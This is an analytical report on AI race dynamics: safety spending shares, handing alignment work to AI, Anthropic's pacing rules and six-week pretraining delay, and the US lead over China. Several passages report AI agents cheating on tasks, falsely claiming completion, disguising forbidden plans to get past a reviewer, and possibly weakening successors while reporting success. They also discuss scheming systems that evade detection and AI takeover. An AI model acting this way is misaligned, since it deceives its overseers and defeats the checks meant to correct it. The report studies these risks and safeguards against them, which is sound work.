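If AI makes alignment and capabilities research both ten times faster, a/c is still 1 and alignment is no more likely to keep pace. The table shows what the condition requires of a company that spends 5% on safety and 95% on capabilities.

| Work to align a generation, compared with building it | How many times more AI must speed up safety research than capabilities research | Safety share that would be enough if AI sped up both equally |
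|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 5% |
| 10% | 1.9 | 9% |
| 50% | 9.5 | 33% |
| 100% | 19 | 50% |

A 5% share is roughly enough if alignment takes a twentieth as much work as capabilities, and far too little if it takes as much. If alignment gets harder with each generation, r rises, and so does the share required.

A company can also change how it divides its effort over time. Suppose that a rival with the same resources spends nothing on safety and builds a new generation every 6 months. Aligning each generation takes the leader a tenth as much work as building it, or 0.6 months if everyone works on it. A leader that always keeps 95% of its effort on capabilities needs 12 months to align each generation (0.6/0.05). If it waits for alignment to finish before moving on, it loses 6 months of its lead per generation. If it instead moves everyone to alignment as soon as the model is otherwise ready,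 each generation takes 6.6 months and it loses only 0.6. A 6-month lead would then last ten generations instead of one.

The example assumes that the whole workforce is useful for alignment and that adding workers always speeds up the work. AI systems make the first assumption more realistic, since a company can reassign a million copies of a model much more easily than it can retrain its staff. The second assumption fails whenever researchers have to wait for a long experiment.

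### Handing all safety work to AI

In an online debate, an alignment researcher worked through the 5% case in more detail. The company in his scenario never slows down for long, and it spends 5% of its resources on preventing an AI takeover, in addition to any safety work that pays for itself commercially. By the time its AI is capable enough to do all the safety work, the company must have aligned it well enough to trust it. That AI must then keep its successors aligned while 95% of the effort still goes into making them more capable.

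He assumed that such an AI arrives at the end of 2030 and that safety researchers, helped by earlier systems, do about six and a half years' worth of work in the two years before that. He still put the chance of failing to produce a trustworthy AI at about 70% if companies aim their safety work as he expects, and about 25% if they aim it ideally. The estimates differ because they assume different uses of the 5%, and much current safety work does little to show whether people could trust an AI with this job. He later decided that one of the numbers behind the 70% was too pessimistic.

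He is more hopeful about what happens after the handover. His rough guess is that alignment needs 20 years of continuous work by at least 100,000 such AIs before their successors become vastly more capable. If the AIs think 40 times as fast as people, that work would take half a year. He sees a 65% chance that capabilities would advance too far in that time. But the successors that arrive along the way would work faster, perhaps 3 times as fast at first and then 10 times. If the speed rises smoothly, the 20 years of work would take about three weeks. He puts the chance of success at this stage at around 80%.

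He admits that these are guesses based on other guesses. When another participant pointed out that he had earlier described 50 times as much work, he answered that a difference of that size was within his margin of error. With the same number of AIs working at the same average speed, that much work would take almost three years instead of three weeks. The 80% figure isn't very informative, but the calculation shows why the same 5% could be plenty or far too little.

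One critic in the debate thinks alignment is at least as hard as capabilities, which puts the company in the last row of the table or beyond. He also doubts that an AI can be partly aligned in any useful sense. He argues that an AI whose goals differ from ours will eventually notice that it could get more of what it wants by taking control. He is about 70% confident that any AI able to solve alignment could also outwit people. If so, the handover would be fatal, however much effort the company put into safety afterwards.

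The researcher agrees that handing over to a seriously misaligned AI would probably be fatal. But he expects companies to make real progress on alignment before any handover, and the critic mostly does not. They also disagree about whether an AI has to share human values completely. If honest, careful systems of roughly human ability can do good alignment research without sharing those values completely, the company has a chance to improve alignment step by step.

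### Research that is hard to score

Cotton-Barratt expected capabilities research to pull ahead because it is easier to score. Pachocki reports the same tendency in today's training methods, which generally improve easily measured skills faster. He warns that progress on alignment may not outpace progress in general intelligence by enough.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that automated alignment research could produce a false sense of safety even if the AIs doing it are trying to help. Before relying on a new system, researchers have to estimate the chance that it is secretly pursuing its own aims, which no experiment measures directly. They have to judge, for instance, how well a good result on an honesty test predicts the behavior of a much more capable system in a situation where it could do serious harm. People often judge such questions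 badly, and an AI trained to satisfy human reviewers will tend to make the mistakes that those reviewers don't notice.

AI systems doing alignment research may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for hidden scheming and gives the file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Because copies of one model share the same training, a thousand of their experiments could all rest on the same wrong assumption, and reviewers who treated the results as independent would become far too confident. Later work exposes this kind of error in most sciences, but in alignment the correction might come only after a company has deployed a misaligned system.

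There are already some signs of the problem. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People can catch most of these errors today because they can check whether a program works.

However, the difference between safety and capabilities research may shrink. In the online debate, one participant argued that advanced capabilities research will also involve long projects whose results are hard to judge, so companies will have to learn how to get AI to do such work well anyway. Alignment researchers also have to wait for future systems before they can study them, which will be less of a problem once those systems exist. The researcher who made the 5% estimate replied that scheming systems are unusually hard to study because they try to avoid detection. The participant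 agreed that this applies to research on schemers, but said much alignment work doesn't require one. Researchers can test safeguards against a model deliberately trained to misbehave, and they can improve oversight without any schemer.

Pachocki also draws hope from OpenAI's experience that capabilities research sometimes produces safety methods. RLHF and the monitoring of written reasoning both grew out of general progress in AI. These methods lower the tax, but they don't give a careful developer an advantage if rivals get them too, as they may.

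### AI researchers that mislead

An AI researcher with aims of its own could deliberately weaken its successor's alignment and report success. The August study gives a small example of this difficulty. Chen and colleagues had a monitor read the records of all 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. In eight, it disguised a forbidden plan to try to get it past the reviewer. None of the disguised plans ranked near the top.

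Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its bad intentions in its written reasoning. It warns that this may not hold for future models, and OpenAI's results with Astra make that warning more pressing. Using teams of AI agents may add to the risk, because Anthropic found in separate work that teams produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

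Developers have some protection as long as they can check the result without trusting the AI researcher. Chen and colleagues kept the final tests out of the agents' reach, had a separate copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read the agents' code, and scored the finished model separately. An agent would have had to defeat all of these safeguards to pass off a useless method as a good one. They work well when there is a reliable final test. There is no reliable test yet for whether a more capable system has hidden aims, the question Bowkis and colleagues raise. People would therefore have to rely more on the AI researcher's judgement in the area where a misaligned researcher could do the most damage.

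### Whether companies would move their effort

Companies already employ many human-level researchers, and most of them work on capabilities. One contributor to the debate sees no reason for this to change once the researchers are AI systems. The contributor expects the second-placed company to be only a few months behind, so the leader will again say that it can't risk stopping.

OpenAI's record gives some support to this. Fortune (2024) reported that the company never fulfilled a pledge to give 20% of its computing power to alignment, and that the team meant to receive it had struggled to get the chips it needed. Moving chips away from a dangerous model doesn't necessarily move them to safety work. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August 2026, the computing power for that class of models fell by 59% within a week, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should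 keep scaling at maximum speed*. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power.

The contributor's critics reply that a company may not have to change its priorities. If 5% of its effort is enough now, 5% of a far larger and more capable AI workforce might be enough later. A shortage of computing power might also slow capabilities research more than alignment research, which would raise a/c. Companies may also take more precautions once the danger is obvious. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment work into its secure new environments first. In September, Sam Altman told reporters that pacing means pushing "safety and alignment ahead of capabilities" (Raj, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public until its AI models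 are safe*).

*Six thoughts on AI safety* rejects the plan of building an AI scientist first and then having it solve alignment, because by the time AI is superhuman at safety research, companies will already have deployed it widely, including where it could do great harm. New methods also take time to spread. Researchers knew in 1996 that MD5, a widely used method for checking data, had weaknesses, but many systems still used it in 2020. The essay recommends always spending a fixed and sufficiently high share of computing power on safety, so that nobody has to decide in the middle of a race when to switch to safety work.

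A fixed share is less efficient than moving everyone to alignment at the right moment, as the example of the 6-month lead shows, but it doesn't depend on a company recognising that moment. If companies published the figure, it would also be easier for outsiders to check. In its August announcement, OpenAI reported how much computing power it takes to monitor its models, but not what share of its total computing power goes to safety.

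## Company rules that tie pausing to the lead, and Anthropic's six-week delay

A company can also publish a rule for when it would stop before the race gets close. Anthropic did this in 2023, when it promised to stop if its safety measures fell behind its models. In February 2026 it made pausing depend on how far ahead it was. Nine months later it announced that it had delayed its next model by at least six weeks, although competing companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

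### Why Anthropic wants to be at the frontier

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explains the company's strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He thinks the risk from AI depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it. A careful company at the frontier can therefore reduce the risk from everyone's models by publishing safety methods that others adopt and showing that responsible practices are possible. He calls this a "race to the top".

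Amodei mainly wants the leader's practices to spread to other companies. He says he does not mean rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. In Karnofsky's scenario, by contrast, careful developers need a lead so that their safe systems can outweigh the dangerous ones. Amodei's best example is hiring. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits do this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

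He admits that although a leading company can do more to improve other companies' practices, being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He adds that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. If so, Anthropic would lose only some of its influence by slowing down and losing first place. His other reason for continuing is to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first.

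Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is running two races and drawing its rivals into both. They may copy its precautions, but they also try harder to catch up. He considers even Anthropic's precautions "woefully inadequate", so he thinks this is a bad trade, especially if a company can set a good example from second place. On the hiring example, he worries that candidates may praise a practice to help them get a job at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much recruits care about it.

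Even if the hiring effect is as strong as Amodei believes, it favours practices that recruits know and care about. An expensive precaution inside a training run may never affect where they choose to work.

### From a promise to pause to a condition about the lead

Until 2026, Anthropic's safety promise did not depend on what its rivals did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks "below acceptable levels". According to GovAI, this meant pausing if Anthropic couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

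The promise was less firm than it sounded. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned in earlier versions that it might if other developers didn't adhere to similar commitments. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A critic commenting on the post says that in almost every conversation, Anthropic employees had told him the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it.

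Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. That month, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Version 3.0 has an appendix for commitments related to competitors, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from July, retains it.

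The condition fits Anthropic's argument that less responsible developers could take the lead if it slowed down alone. It also resembles the 2013 race model, in which the leader can take full safety precautions and still win only if its lead is large enough.

But the condition removes the duty to pause when the race is closest, which in that model is also when developers take the most risk. A follower can also release the leader from this duty by catching up, whether or not anyone's models have become safer.

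Anthropic also has to judge its own lead, which requires guessing what its rivals have built but not released. A company that wants to continue has a reason to overestimate their progress. If Anthropic thinks a rival is two months behind when it is actually six months behind, it may wrongly decide that its lead is too short for a pause.

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. It would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly, conclude that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

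OpenAI's clause applies only if a rival releases something dangerous, not if the rival is merely close. Outsiders can usually see a release, so they can check this condition more easily than the size of a lead. But the clause could lead to a gradual decline in standards. Suppose two companies promise to stay slightly safer than the least safe company in the industry. If that company drops a precaution, the other two may relax as well without breaking their promises.

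### How short the leads are

The research group Epoch AI counted 17 changes in the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a significant lead means more than a few months, Anthropic will seldom be far enough ahead of its American competitors for its condition to require a pause.

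Time at the top is only a rough measure of a lead because it depends on when companies release their models. Two companies whose research is level can trade first place repeatedly. The measure also leaves out models that a company hasn't released. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, quotes Amodei's later estimate that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". So Anthropic seems to have had a longer lead that spring than public releases would suggest.

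Anthropic's estimate of the danger from misaligned models has risen slightly. It rated the risk "very low" in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 and "low" in its September card for Opus 5.5, which it still released. The increase is weak evidence that alignment is getting harder. A company can raise such a rating because a model behaves worse, because the same faults could do more harm in a more capable model, or because the company's tests have become less convincing. Either of the last two reasons would support the argument that the lead shrinks, even if the newer model behaved better.

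### What Amodei wants to do with more time

In 2023, Amodei thought pausing AI made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers could learn little from them about aligning dangerous systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argues that researchers can now learn a great deal from models about how to build AI well and how it goes wrong.

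Two developments convinced Amodei that companies should slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm could take over much of the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He urges every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

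He hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time to work on alignment and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), test for longer and run companies more reliably.

No American company could provide that much time from its own lead. If a company three months ahead waited for a year, its rivals would pass it and spend the other nine months in front. Amodei's plan therefore needs other developers to slow down too. It has three steps:

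1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

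Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also supported the proposal, but that President Trump rejected a slowdown.

Employees of frontier AI companies had asked for something similar in July. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatories, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They said the world lacks the technical and political means for one, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

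Some signatories go further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

### The six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, in which it acquires most of its basic abilities. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than the company could yet meet. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident or suspected incident had caused the delay. Anthropic will extend the delay if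 its alignment and security work isn't good enough by January.

Anthropic made other changes besides the delay. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were moving. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers, which makes the models' weights harder to steal. It has also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. It will not put new frontier models on general release until it gets better at detecting misuse.

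Anthropic continued much of its other work, including smaller research experiments. Amodei acknowledges that these experiments will make up for some of the lost time, though by no means all of it. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

Tech Trenches doubts that the pause deserves much credit, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining starts. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether the company simply finished one round of pretraining and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replies that faking such a public claim would be risky, because an employee could expose it.

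Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing provides some better evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic had already disclosed there, in October, a delay of "more than a month" to protect the model from theft. Tech Trenches concedes that a false statement in the prospectus could have legal consequences. The prospectus confirms that Anthropic changed its plans, but it can't show whether the extra time will make the model safer. Evaluators working inside the company might be able to judge that.

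Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. The rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because an index provider was adding the shares to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced some funds to buy them.

### Six weeks or three days

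Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, and it is nearly as long as the median stay at the top in Epoch's count. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If a rival has sped up as much, it can make about as much progress during a six-week delay as it used to make in twelve weeks.

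Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a much smaller figure. In his group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate.

Both figures can be right because they measure different things. Customers may wait six weeks longer for the next model, but researchers continue to find better methods in the meantime, so pretraining can start from a better design. Anthropic therefore loses much less progress than it would if all its research had stopped for six weeks.

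This means Anthropic gives up less by delaying, but the delay also does less to slow AI down. Most of the delay's value has to come from what the company does with the time. Moving more than 100 people to safety work may matter more than when the training run happens, because it changes how Anthropic divides its effort between safety and capabilities.

### A waiting period before new models help build the next

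Anthropic has also adopted a rule that Amodei calls an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Alignment, safety and security research are exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days from every frontier company, and to let a qualified agency extend it.

He is trying to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next without people taking part in the process or understanding it. He says AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon. He compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which slows the reaction without stopping it.

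A fixed wait slows development proportionally more when development is faster. Suppose each generation of models takes six months to develop, and work on the next cannot begin until the wait ends. A 60-day wait then lengthens the cycle by about a third. If AI cuts development time to one month, the same wait triples that. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

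Lifland's group estimated how much such waits would delay two milestones. The estimates are medians of wide distributions. For the longer wait, the group generously assumed that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
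| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland thinks the idea is promising but wants a longer wait. Even 90 days would fall well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and would therefore probably require an international agreement.

Unlike a single delay in pretraining, the waiting period recurs with every generation. If only Anthropic observed a 14-day wait, and each wait delayed it by the full 14 days, a three-month lead would run out during the seventh generation. With a 60-day wait, the lead would run out during the second. A company could try the 14-day wait alone, but it could hardly sustain the 60-day wait without a law that applied to its rivals.

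Such a law would need a clear boundary between capabilities research and safety research. For now, Anthropic decides for itself which projects are exempt. Some work is both, such as teaching a model to check its own reasoning, and a company in a hurry could describe much of its research as partly safety work.

The speed limit is one of five principles that Amodei proposes for legislation. Companies would also have to assess the risks before each frontier training run, undergo testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, and accept embedded evaluators. The government would control the pace of frontier development by blocking models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

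Lifland would prefer to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. He expects disputes over decisions to block particular models, because the science of risk assessment is still too crude to settle them. A limit on computing power would avoid some of these disputes, since inspectors can measure how much computing power a company uses more easily than how safe its model is.

### OpenAI's proposal on the same day

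OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, came out a few hours after Amodei's essay. It proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports their view that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control.

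Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the test to focus on monitorability, which its own Astra models had weakened.

OpenAI would decide when a model has reached a threshold by combining other tests with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the actual next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If that probability improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and plans to publish its progress.

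Laboratories calculate the measure differently, as Pachocki acknowledges, so their figures are hard to compare against a common limit. The measure also reflects how well a model predicts ordinary text, not how it behaves. A company could use reinforcement learning to make a model much better at long tasks without improving those predictions, which is why the other tests would matter.

Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. They write that OpenAI's September pause came at a "real competitive cost". They want common standards so that a cautious company doesn't lose out to one that disregards the risks. But according to UA.News, they don't explain what governments should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei's proposal is more complete here, because it would let an agency block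 a model.

### The charge that the leaders want to shut others out

Some critics think the proposed rules would mainly protect the companies already ahead. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of pursuing "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes its industry's rules to its own advantage. In October 2026, somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, which gave its critics more to criticize. One of Anthropic's leading lobbyists then promised to revise the draft, including its provisions on whether federal rules would override state laws.

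Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, makes a similar charge in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He argues that if the rules cover only companies that can afford large legal teams, those companies will write the rules and then keep newcomers out. He also objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it.

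The economist Alex Tabarrok finds the charge of regulatory capture unconvincing, UA.News reports. He argues that companies usually gain that kind of influence slowly and out of sight, whereas the AI debate is public and most people are wary of the industry. His argument is a reason to doubt that Anthropic will get whatever rules it wants, though the leaked draft shows that some of the work of shaping them happens in private.

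The charge fits some of Amodei's principles better than others. Licensed testing and regular audits have fixed costs, which large companies can bear more easily than small ones. A waiting period, however, burdens the leaders because it applies to companies whose new models advance the frontier. A start-up well behind them would not have to wait and could use the time to catch up. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and opposes reducing companies' legal liability for harm, positions that a company seeking only protection would be unlikely to take.

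Le Pogam's worry about officials is harder to answer. An agency that can lengthen the waiting period or block a model could favour one company over another. Amodei would require the agency to follow a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

### Whether one company's delay can help

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post uses rough numbers to explain why Anthropic might refuse to stop alone. The commenter assumes an 80% chance of a good outcome if Anthropic is the first to build extremely capable AI, and a 60% chance if a rival is. If each is equally likely to be first, the overall chance is 70%.

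If a delay reduces Anthropic's chance of being first from 50% to 40%, Anthropic has to use the extra time to raise its own chance of success from 80% to 85% to break even, since 0.4 × 85% + 0.6 × 60% is again 70%. The improvement it needs depends heavily on how much lower the rival's chance of success is.

| Chance of success if the rival is first | Chance of success Anthropic needs after the delay to break even |
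|---|---|
| 75% | 81% |
| 60% | 85% |
| 40% | 90% |

The less a company trusts its rivals, the more a delay has to improve safety to be worthwhile. Careful companies often stay at the frontier because they distrust their rivals, which may explain why they find it hard to slow down alone. If its rival waits equally long, Anthropic's chance of being first doesn't change, so any improvement in safety is a gain.

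A six-week delay probably changes Anthropic's chance of being first by much less than ten percentage points, particularly if Lifland is right that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days. OpenAI also lost several weeks to its own pauses in 2026. So the delay could be worthwhile even if it makes Anthropic's next model only slightly safer. But for a year's delay, Gan's model suggests that one company slowing down alone achieves far less than a common rule.

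Better security can help even if no other company follows Anthropic's example. A rival that steals a model's weights catches up at once. If Anthropic has a three-month lead and a 20% chance of losing all of it to theft, it loses 0.6 months on average. Six weeks of security work that removed that risk could shorten the lead by up to 1.4 months, which is more than the 0.6 months it would save. But the same protection would cover later models and keep a capable system away from people who might remove its safeguards.

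The delay could also help by changing what other companies do, as Amodei hopes, but the evidence for this is mixed. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise about embedded evaluators within days, but in its 30 November essay it did not match the delay. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the last on 18 November. Rivals seem more willing to copy a commitment to outside scrutiny than one that delays them by weeks. Amodei himself writes that the only way to ensure wide compliance is to put the rules into law.

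## The American lead over China under a slowdown

A law could make every American company slow down together, so that none lost ground to the others, but they might still lose ground to Chinese companies. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks, the former White House adviser, has argued that every month counts because the United States is only six to nine months ahead. That is longer than the leads American companies usually have over one another, so it is a good test of how much safety work a lead can allow time for.

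If Chinese companies keep up their pace, American companies can't gain more time from a slowdown than the length of their lead. Suppose the lead is 9 months and American progress falls to half speed. The lead then lasts 18 months, during which American companies do 9 months' worth of development. They gain 9 extra months for safety, the same as if they had stopped completely for 9 months.

### How far behind Chinese models are

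Most estimates put the best Chinese models about four to seven months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI finds an average gap of seven months on its Capabilities Index since 2023, with a range of four to 14. It also finds that open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. NDTV reports that the UK AI Security Institute puts leading Chinese open models four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, used a figure of six to seven months in December 2026.

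These estimates differ partly because they compare different models over different periods. Epoch's seven-month average includes years when China was further behind. Its four-month figure covers only part of 2026. That figure includes open models from any country but leaves out closed Chinese models.

The measured gap also depends on the test. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says that many companies buy training data for the benchmarks they are behind on, which can raise a model's scores more than its general ability. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's four-month gap, the true gap would be nearly eight months. But private tests may exaggerate the gap if researchers run the open models through outside providers that don't get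 full performance from them.

Epoch also dates models by their public release, but American companies hold some models back. ChinaTalk's writer adds two months for this, a personal estimate, which makes the full lead about nine months.

A single release can change how large the American lead appears. After the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But by late November the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best American model scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The article says the gap could grow to nine months.

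All these figures measure the time since American models were as good as Chinese models are now. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that one can also ask how long Chinese models will take to reach the present American level. That is harder to estimate, but it matters more for a slowdown. If Chinese progress fell to half its usual speed, a seven-month gap would take 14 months to close, even if American companies stopped completely.

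### Which side is more careful

A lead held by American companies is safe only if their systems are safe, and being American doesn't guarantee that, since the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were American. OpenAI and Anthropic then slowed down somewhat to reduce the risk, which showed some care. The American government has also become stricter. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that alarm over the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos led the White House to effectively require approval before companies release frontier models.

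Chinese companies have released powerful models more freely. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, says its open model GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding security flaws. It reported a score of 83.8% for Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* notes that nobody has independently verified this and that the test is only one measure of hacking ability. Still, Z.ai can't take back an open model if it turns out to be dangerous. Anthropic says Chinese developers release near-frontier models without guardrails, but it competes with those developers and wants Congress to restrict them.

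Chinese officials have been discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models since June, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. They have not decided anything, and such limits could keep a model inside China without making it any safer.

Overall, the evidence suggests that the leading American companies currently take more precautions than Chinese companies do. But the American companies' models are also more dangerous, so they have faced more situations that call for precautions. A Chinese company six months behind has not yet had to decide what to do with a model like GPT-6 Astra.

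### What drafting is worth

ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow down without losing its lead because Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress. This resembles drafting in cycling, where a rider close behind the leader meets less wind. A follower in AI can copy proven methods and published ideas, buy training data and practice tasks months later at a fraction of the price, or steal secrets.

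One form of drafting is distillation, in which a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This saves work because frontier models now learn many of their skills through reinforcement learning, an expensive process of trial and error. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes an experiment in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its best model, raising the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%.

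Distillation is often legitimate. Companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models (CNAS, 2026), and a columnist in Daily Maverick (2026) claims that American companies routinely distil one another's models. The dispute is over Chinese companies doing it without permission and on a huge scale. Anthropic reported in September that five of them had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the gains in Kimi K3 and attributes them to changes in the model's architecture.

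To estimate what distillation is worth, ChinaTalk relies on the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank:

1. The top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese ones.
2. Judging by how capabilities have grown with computing power, this should put them about 13 months ahead.
3. Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months for China.

ChinaTalk adds these 6.5 months to the measured gap of about seven months and concludes that without drafting, China would be 13 to 14 months behind. Counting other kinds of drafting might raise this estimate somewhat.

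The third step is the weakest, because it rests on a few experiments such as DeepSeek's. Saif Khan also estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, but he has worked with the Institute for Progress, so his estimate is probably not independent. The second step is uncertain too. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates ten times the computing power with a lead of one to two years, whereas the institute's figures imply about 11 months. By contrast, AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicted a gap of only three to six months despite a fivefold American advantage. It notes that both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses.

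China might also be close behind because its companies are more inventive with fewer chips, though ChinaTalk doubts this. Companies with more chips can run more experiments, and clever Chinese methods spread to American companies too. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* says that the founder of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models. He reportedly said that distillation could at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to get ahead.

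### Limits on computing power and automated research

A government could slow AI by limiting how much computing power companies use for research. ChinaTalk expects this to use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it, because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the computing power the last one took.

If a 16-fold advantage in computing power, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, as the institute's figures suggest, each doubling is worth roughly 3.25 months. Halving American computing power would therefore reduce the lead without drafting from 13 months to 9.75. American companies would then be about five months ahead if distillation still closed half of the lead, or about three months ahead if it still closed 6.5 months.

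This is a one-time loss. But if the limit froze American computing power while China's kept growing, each doubling of China's would reduce the American advantage by another 3.25 months, and four doublings would eliminate it.

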